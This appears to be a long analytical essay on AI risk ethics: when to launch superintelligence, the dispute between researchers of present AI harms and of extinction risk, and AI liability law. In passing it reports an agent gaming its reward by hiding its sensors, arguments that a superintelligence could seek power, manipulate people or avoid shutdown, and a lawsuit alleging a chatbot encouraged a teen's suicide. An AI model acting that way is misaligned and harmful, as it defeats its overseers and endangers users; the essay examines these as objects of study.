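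Adding up the claims favours waiting instead. If 60 million people are in the patient's position, they would gain about 42 billion years in total from launching now, while two billion children would gain about 930 billion from waiting. Partial aggregation also favours waiting, because a child's claim to 466 years is surely relevant to a patient's claim to 699.

The patient's advantage also disappears if her cure is uncertain. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10 per cent chance of producing a treatment in time to save her. Launching now then gives her about 70 years in expectation. Her claim falls to 69 years and the child's becomes the strongest of the three, even though the patient is just as ill and as easy to identify as before.

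If AI could add only 20 years to each life, the child would have reason to oppose launching at all at a 50 per cent risk. The patient's expected remaining life would rise from 1 year to 10.5, a gain of 9.5, while the child's would fall from 70 years to 45, a loss of 25. On the ex ante view, the child's claim is more than twice as strong as the patient's because the child has much more ordinary life to lose.

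Bostrom accepts that the old and the young have conflicting interests, but his figures imply a sharper conflict than his averages suggest. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that he expects people to have after a successful launch of advanced AI. Unless AI would greatly improve her life in other ways, she has no self-interested reason to hurry, and should wait as long as safety is improving and her risk of death stays low.

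People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers, but Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He worries more that if the people who decide are always too young and healthy to need a launch soon, each generation of them may have a reason to put it off.

### Killing 97 per cent to extend the lives of 3 per cent

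Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter used this to construct an unpleasant deal in which we kill 97 per cent of people for certain and the other 3 per cent live for another 1,400 years. The average remaining life expectancy is then 42 years, so the simple model ranks the deal above doing nothing.

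Nearly everyone would find this deal horrifying. The commenter argues that a launch with a 97 per cent risk of extinction is even worse, because the deal leaves survivors who can have children and carry on what people value. The commenter concludes that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should reject the launch more firmly than the deal.

Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only when life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the years are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. The lottery also makes people's lives extremely unequal, even if everyone had the same chance of being chosen.

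The commenter answered that the objection also applies to lower risks. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32 per cent. The matching deal would kill about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Ex ante, a random lottery and a launch with the same risk are identical, since each person has the same chance of dying and the same chance of a very long life. Frick can still reject the lottery using his Decomposition Test, because the killers would have to justify themselves to particular people after the draw, and a launch has no such step. But this only explains an additional way in which the lottery is wrong, and is no reason to think the launch is right. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress may excuse a government that declines to ban AI, but it is a much weaker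 excuse for a company that switches on a system it knows has a one in three chance of killing everyone.

### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent". A heart patient decides whether to have her own operation, but launching advanced AI is more like operating on everybody at once, including people who refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a permanent ban.

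Häggström doubts that people offered a chance to live to 1,000 would accept even a 1 per cent risk that AI kills everyone in 2030, let alone the 95 per cent risk that is acceptable under the basic model if safety research makes no progress. Bostrom could say that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström thinks imposing such a gamble on them for their own good is an unattractive kind of paternalism.

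In reply to readers who raised similar complaints, Bostrom pointed out that a surgical patient makes the final decision but may want someone to work out the odds first, and that his calculations can inform a decision whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation but not of the analogy with surgery, since a risky operation is permissible largely because the patient has agreed to it. The dying patient can't accept a 50 per cent risk of death on behalf of the child, even though she can accept it for herself.

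Häggström's proposal to require majority consent would not be neutral between the dying and the healthy either. Most people are not about to die, so they would probably vote for delay and could outvote the patients who cannot wait. Someone who thinks actual sufferers have absolute priority would therefore have to object to the proposal.

Häggström also describes Bostrom's restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets him disown the reckless conclusions others may draw from the paper. Bostrom said he would not defend the restriction as correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth examining separately. He also conceded that people would plausibly quote the paper without its qualifications to support faster AI development.

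The restriction makes a large difference. Existing people may care about what happens after they die. The commenter who proposed the 97 per cent deal also reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and each person still expects to live for about 1,000 years. In every case in Bostrom's basic table, the launch comes at least four years later.

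### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for speed is strongest if nothing else can save the people who are dying, and Bostrom allows that other medical advances would weaken it. If superintelligence were ready today with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause in his model would be 1.3 years. If the ordinary death rate had already fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if we also halved the discount rate to 1.5 per cent. He thinks that if we became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of us would still be alive to benefit.

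One reader complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely medical progress is during a delay. This is a serious gap, because a 40-year-old who can expect better treatments by the age of 70 has much less reason to gamble on advanced AI now. Bostrom offered no probability in his reply, but said that research on ageing has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change global death rates. He agreed that medical progress would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, and that AI might speed it up before reaching superintelligence. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the available AI can do the most for medicine. A pause that stopped only the most dangerous systems could preserve much of whatever hope the dying patient had, because researchers could keep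 using less capable AI to look for a cure.

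## The dispute over present AI harms and AI extinction, 2023 to 2026

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Two months later, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many academics, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

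Researchers who study the harm AI already does objected to the letter almost at once. It had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

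In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in the *Noema* magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence was too unlikely to be a global priority. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, warned that ranking hypothetical extinction above existing harms diverts money and legislators' attention from those harms. Jecker and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2024.

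The critics usually combine three arguments. The moral one is that actual victims have a stronger claim to help than possible ones. The evidential one is that extinction is too speculative to plan for. The practical one is that talking about extinction diverts attention from people we could help now. Any one of these could be right even if the other two are wrong.

### Whom does the moral argument favour?

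Jecker and colleagues come closest to a moral argument that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. They worry that people who care mainly about the far future could justify sacrificing the rights and interests of people alive today, especially disadvantaged people, to prevent a prophesied extinction. They also draw on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic of solidarity. They describe it as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards present people.

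This is a good objection to sacrificing living people for people who may never exist, but a poor objection to preventing a disaster that could also kill the living. A mother who puts her family first, for example, has a strong reason to care whether AI will kill her children.

The statement from DAIR suggests a different moral reason, responsibility. If a company's software rejects a job applicant because of her race, the company owes her something, however likely a later catastrophe may be. But only the company has that obligation, so it doesn't settle whether a foundation that has harmed nobody should pay for audits of hiring software or for research on controlling advanced AI.

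Most of the critics' proposals wouldn't do much for people who have already suffered harm, either. Transparency rules for hiring software would protect next year's applicants but wouldn't give last year's rejected applicant the job. Nobody can identify next year's applicants yet, so they are statistical victims, like the people whom safety research might save. Richards and colleagues say our foremost concern should be suffering that "existing and soon-to-exist technologies" make possible, which also includes harm that hasn't happened yet. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. A death from an autonomous weapon next year is a future harm too. The critics' main reason for putting such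 harms ahead of extinction seems to be that we understand them better and can be more confident they will happen, which is a point about evidence.

### How likely is extinction?

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe us out, but think people would have several chances to intervene first. One species usually drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting it or by changing its environment. AI isn't competing with us for resources, because we supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and keep us alive, at least until machines could run every mine, factory and power plant without us.

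Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would protect us, since a superintelligence might manipulate people into giving it what it needs. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but people have to use them, and Swoboda and colleagues note that the 2023 call for a pause can be seen as an attempt to do so. Richards and colleagues ask why, if the danger is real, we don't stop all AI research. They suspect that most researchers would reject this, though many leading researchers had just asked for a temporary halt to the most advanced work.

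A more detailed challenge comes from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Many people expect advanced AI to be dangerous because power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with goals we didn't intend would try to get power at our expense. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
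- Many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't establish the second, and the second doesn't establish the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish it.

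Thorstad accepts that training can give systems the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But such examples often involve very simple systems. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

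Thorstad also criticises a well-known mathematical argument that if we rearrange an agent's preferences in every possible way, most of the results favour avoiding shutdown. There are also many more ways to rob or hurt an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a person likely to harm her. To predict how an AI will behave, we need to know which preferences its training is likely to produce.

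Thorstad's objection to the counting argument is strong. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a system can describe the right thing to do without being motivated to do it. Häggström (2024) makes this point in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* against two other philosophers, who had argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people is wrong. Thorstad also addresses only AI that seeks power for itself. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second route to extinction, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

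### Doubt about a risk and priority for the present

Thorstad says that doubts about how likely these threats are may make other causes "relatively more attractive". This is true, but it's different from saying that present victims come first. Suppose one programme would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths from AI systems already in use, and another would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If that risk is 5 per cent, the second programme prevents 40 million expected deaths. If Thorstad persuades us that the risk is only one in a million, the figure falls to 800, and we should choose the first programme even if we give present victims no priority.

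Someone who counts each present death as five would switch to the first programme when the risk fell below about 6 in a million, while someone who counts all deaths equally would switch at about 1 in a million. They would choose differently only within that narrow range. So nearly all of people's disagreement should be about the size of the risk, unless they give present victims absolute priority or refuse to add up small claims, as some contractualists do.

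The two reasons can also support different choices. A hospital might have weak evidence that its software is causing doctors to miss cancers now, and know for certain that an update due next month will miscalculate insulin doses. If it can investigate only one problem before then, and both harms would be equally serious, someone who goes by the strength of the evidence would start with the update, while someone who wants to help people already suffering harm might start with the cancer software, although that harm may not exist.

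Jecker and colleagues complain that forecasts of extinction from AI lack the kind of statistics we have for asteroid strikes. They support this by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the danger. He and his critics can agree that these statistics do not exist and still draw opposite conclusions, because their absence makes an estimate less certain but does not show that the risk is small.

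### How low must the risk be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that *Nature*'s editors ignored a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

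For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Even a 1 in 10 million risk of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Price doesn't claim to know how likely extinction is. He argues that anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs very good evidence that it's tiny, and *Nature*'s editors offered nothing close to that. Thorstad doesn't offer it either, since an unconvincing argument for a 5 per cent risk isn't evidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

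Price's rule is a good answer to an editorial that tells people to stop talking about a risk. It's less effective against Richards and colleagues, who want some research on extinction to continue and object only to making it a global priority. A rule about when to take a risk seriously doesn't settle how much we should spend on it. Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite loss of going to hell outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely hell is. But the deaths of 8 billion people are a finite loss, so a small enough risk of extinction can still matter less than something else.

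They also note that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes. That comparison too depends on how large each risk is. A 5 per cent risk from AI would be 50,000 times the one-in-a-million asteroid risk that Rethink Priorities used.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends studying futures within a "technological horizon", meaning those we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within this horizon, we can ask what dangers would follow if a system gained a certain ability, without predicting that it will. For example, if AI agents could carry out long tasks unsupervised and large platforms controlled those agents, we should expect the platforms to become more powerful.

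Lazar's best example comes from work on present harms. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and proposed ways to prevent it. He thinks the actual harm has been smaller than their warnings might have led us to expect, partly because those warnings worked. More people would have suffered discrimination if critics had allowed research only on those who had already experienced it.

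He criticizes much writing about extinction for often treating the outcome as if it followed from the technology alone, whatever people do. But he suspects that even AI able to transform every part of society is within the horizon. He thinks there is a real chance that companies will develop it within a decade, and that it will resemble the systems they build now. If he's right, we can already study some of its dangers. He concedes that if such AI will be nothing like today's, ethical work on it is neither feasible nor urgent.

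### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The practical argument applies even if extinction is a serious possibility, because talking about it might still lead people to neglect other harms. Häggström describes two possibilities. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI, more attention to extinction means less for bias and privacy. But if news about extinction makes people more interested in AI generally, every AI problem may get more attention.

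Hoes and Gilardi tested this with three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

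This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination. It can't show how the two subjects compete for space in the news, because the researchers asked about both kinds of harm. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a wrongful arrest, readers who would have cared about the arrest may never hear of it. A much smaller survey of 82 people, which Häggström also cites, likewise found no sign of distraction. Respondents were more supportive of policies against AI bias if the researcher had first asked them about AI safety.

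Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues also cite measurements from 2023. After the two public statements that spring, several prominent critics of present AI harms gained Twitter followers faster than before, and online searches for them and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, more searches about extinction were associated with fewer searches about copyright, but also with more for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. For most topics there was no clear effect. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

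Swoboda and colleagues then examine how talk of extinction is supposed to distract from present harms. They identify four effects that critics attribute to such talk, and ask whether each one is real, whether the talk caused it and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Is it happening? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
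|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | They are prominent, but many others take part | More likely their existing wealth and power | It could |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence | Probably not | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
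| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws and orders suggest otherwise | Unlikely; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They aren't neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Some of their evidence is also weak. For instance, to show that companies don't hide behind future risks, they cite a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company could do that and still prefer to talk in public about the distant future. But the burden of proof is on the critics, who claim that talk of extinction causes neglect, and they have produced very little evidence.

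### Money and laws

Budgets and legislative timetables are much less flexible than public concern. If a foundation has $10 million to spend on AI and gives $4 million to research on extinction, only $6 million is left for everything else, however much its directors care about both. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year.

The funding figures don't show what would have happened if donors hadn't become interested in AI extinction risk. Suppose a group that fights biased software raised $1 million in 2022 and $1.2 million in 2023. Without that interest, it might have raised $1.5 million in 2023, or only $900,000, because news about extinction risk may also have drawn donors to other work on AI. To find out, we would need to know how donors chose between applications, and whether the money for work on extinction risk came from budgets for AI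 or for other causes. Counting bills has the same weakness, since a bill on deepfakes can pass even if legislators spend most of their time on something else.

The measurements also stop at the end of 2023, and the experiments tested only people's immediate reactions to a few headlines. Public concern about AI rose again in the autumn of 2026. A longer period of attention to extinction could crowd out other subjects even if the 2023 surge did not, or it could bring new money to the whole field. Comparing grants and committee schedules from before and after that autumn would test this better than another survey of public worry.

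Lazar calls the complaint that attention is limited "wrong on every level", but also says, more reasonably, that whether one cause detracts from another is an empirical question. The two causes do sometimes conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, which might keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them but make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with large companies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be *some* distraction, because someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about extinction would spend it elsewhere.

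### Problems that both sides study

Researchers usually call work on present harms *AI ethics* and work on catastrophic risks *AI safety*. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to see how much the two fields have in common. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so its papers came from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and researchers.

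Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Only the ethics papers paid much attention to the management of workers by algorithm or to people who cannot appeal against automated decisions, for example, and only the safety papers to systems that improve themselves or collude with one another. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven types of risk that both sides study:

- AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain
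- poorly specified requirements and capabilities
- unreliable tests and benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

Even on these subjects, the two sides often want different things. A woman refused a loan by her bank's AI needs an explanation she can act on, such as that her income was too low. A safety researcher may want to know which parts of a model produce deceptive answers, which would not help the woman. A better test of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones could help them both. HIV treatment turned out to prevent new infections as well, and AI research that helps with both present harms and future risks would likewise make it less important to decide whether people harmed now have a stronger claim than people who might be harmed later.

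The language of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this may come from researchers writing with AI, which makes everyone's prose more alike. Another limitation is that one person categorized all the papers. The study is therefore better evidence that the two sides share subjects than that they are coming to agree.

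### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including both present harms and possible catastrophes. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be by late 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These five came out as the most severe:

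| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

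A catastrophe here means, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That is far short of extinction, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. The differences in average severity are also too small for the exact order to mean much.

The list includes false information, which is already a problem, and dangerous capabilities, some of which have yet to appear, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under current practices. Even with practical precautions, the estimated chance stayed above 10 per cent for inequality and unemployment, and for environmental harm. Critics of work on extinction often raise both issues, which on these estimates could also be catastrophic.

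When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to name the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power and the use of AI for disinformation. Unsafe reliance on AI was eighth among their worries but 20th for severity. The experts had rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose their worries from all 24, which may explain part of the difference. The experts thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. On this view, developers would have a duty both to prevent a disaster and to stop their current products from hurting people.

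### Allies or opponents?

Häggström sees much of the hostility as unnecessary. He traces it to a competition for attention that may not be happening, and to disagreement about whether the risk of extinction is real. He works mainly on AI safety and had expected each side to accuse the other of taking up too much space, but he found that most of the demands to be quiet came from AI ethics. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks the threat of AI replacing humanity is more serious than discrimination, but adds that discrimination is happening now and that we must confront it urgently. Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres left out this last part when they quoted Hinton.

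Häggström also blames his own side for some of the confusion. Many people who work on AI safety have defended their work by appealing to the enormous number of people who might live in the distant future, which can make the problem sound remote. He still accepts that argument, but now thinks it's simpler to say that AI could kill us and our families within years. This simpler argument would answer Jecker and colleagues' worry about sacrificing the living, but not their doubts about how likely such a catastrophe is.

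Häggström regards AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against people who want to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. According to Häggström, Torres rejects this alliance, arguing that the safety movement and the people who want to go faster come from the same set of techno-optimistic movements. Torres expects safety researchers to join the race to build a superintelligence once they believe they can control it. Torres thinks that would be bad even if the technology worked as intended, because the whole project is Western and colonial.

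Häggström finds some truth in this, since the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and went on racing to build more powerful systems. But this doesn't show that everyone who worries about extinction shares those companies' aims. Many such people now want AI development to slow down, and Torres could support that policy without trusting their reasons for it. They would still disagree about whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence, and better estimates of the risk wouldn't settle that.

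## Who can sue: people harmed by software and people only put at risk

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer turned him away because his credit report listed him as a possible terrorist. The credit agency TransUnion used software to compare people's names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a matching name was enough to put a "potential match" alert on someone's file.

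Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with these alerts, including himself. Over seven months TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The files of the other 6,332 contained the same kind of error, but no business had seen it. The class won about $40 million, or nearly $4,900 each, according to Security Magazine. The law firm Goodwin (2021) reports that an appeal court upheld an award to all 8,185 because they had faced "a material risk of harm".

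In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that nobody can get damages in federal court without a concrete harm, meaning one that resembles harms for which courts have traditionally allowed people to sue. Telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, so the 1,853 could seek damages for the false alerts. An error that nobody outside the company reads is more like an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. Congress had required accurate credit files by law, but the majority held that Congress could not "enact an injury into existence" (quoted by JD Supra).

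According to the summary of the decision that the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces, the majority held that people at risk may ask a court for an injunction, an order to prevent the harm, if the danger is imminent and substantial enough. To get damages, they have to show that the harm happened or that being at risk hurt them in some other way, for instance by making them spend money to protect themselves. Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no grounds to sue for the risk she faced.

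Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and the court's three liberal justices joined him. According to the Federalist Society, he argued that people have historically been able to sue over a violation of their private legal rights alone. He also thought the risk was serious, since nearly a quarter of the class had their alerts sent out in only seven months. In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was so speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

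This case is an unusually clean test of whether actual harm matters. All 8,185 people existed, the court knew who they were, and TransUnion had made the same mistake about each of them. If businesses requested reports more or less at random, everyone also began with the same risk, about 23 per cent, of having their report sent out. The majority separated the two groups only by whether TransUnion had then sent the person's report to a business.

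We could instead make people pay for the risks they impose, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend a theory of this kind, taken from the philosopher David McCarthy. Suppose each person whose alert went out lost $5,000. Paying them in full would cost TransUnion about $9.3 million. Dividing the same sum among everyone at risk would give each person about $1,130, so Ramirez would get less than a quarter of his loss, and 6,332 people who lost nothing would be paid. That is a good reason to pay the actual victims, but it doesn't show that they had a stronger claim to protection beforehand, when nobody knew whose report a business would request.

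### Two laws in California and one in Illinois

In the autumn of 2025 California's governor signed two AI laws. One of them, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes, devices such as voice-activated assistants. Its supporters had particular children in mind. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot, and his mother campaigned for the bill. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 while legislators were still considering it.

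The California law requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because a company broke these rules may sue.

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with chemical,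 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for violations. The only private individuals who can sue under the law are employees whose company has punished them for raising the alarm.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on SB 53 and a similar law in New York.

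| | SB 243 (California) | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content shown to minors | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Reports | Yearly, on suicide prevention, from July 2027 | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
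| Who takes action | Injured people | Attorney general | The state |
| Amount | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million the first time, then up to $3 million |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. But as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, so a company that promises little may find it easy to pass. The fines are also small, since a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to the main duties.

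These laws divide only roughly into one for actual victims and two for possible ones. SB 243 is mostly about prevention. A company with no procedure for suicidal users endangers every teenager who confides in its chatbot, but those who aren't harmed apparently can't sue, much like the 6,332 people in TransUnion's files. When Illinois passed its law, a state legislator said there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*.

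### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself, that it was a defective product, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about dangers it knew of. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his misuse of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company points out that its terms forbid asking about self-harm, and claims that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

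In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among them, for people aged 16 to 48. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes *Raine* as one of a growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT. Whether product liability law covers ChatGPT is unsettled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this law applies to products, not services, and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". It is also unclear whether American free speech law protects what a chatbot writes.

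The Raines' claim is uncertain even though the victim is identified and his death is certain, because they still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. Under California law, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, rely on this rule in a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drugs. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* reports that they also want the court to pause OpenAI's new health service. A pause can't help their son, but it could protect strangers who would otherwise take bad advice from the service, so a case brought by an actual victim's family may also protect statistical victims.

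Governments can sue without waiting for a particular family to do so. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Public enforcement can therefore address harms that have already happened as well as possible catastrophes.

### A danger without a plaintiff

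Suppose a company's carelessness gives every American an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of dying in an AI disaster this year. Across 330 million people, that is 3,300 expected deaths. At $7 million for each statistical life, the figure that Shulman and Thornley used, the total cost is about $23 billion. But each person's share is only $70, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action could combine the claims, but after *TransUnion* a federal court wouldn't award damages for the risk alone.

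An injunction would be a better remedy, but a judge would have to find the danger imminent and substantial. An ordinary citizen has little evidence of this because the company holds most of it. If several developers are adding to the same risk, each can also argue that an injunction against it alone would do little to reduce that risk. Disclosure rules and incident reports at least help with the lack of evidence by giving officials information they would not otherwise have.

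If the risks are independent, about 3,300 people die, and their families can soon sue if they can trace the deaths to the company. If everyone lives or dies together, there will almost certainly be no deaths and no lawsuit, and the company may carry on for years without paying anything.

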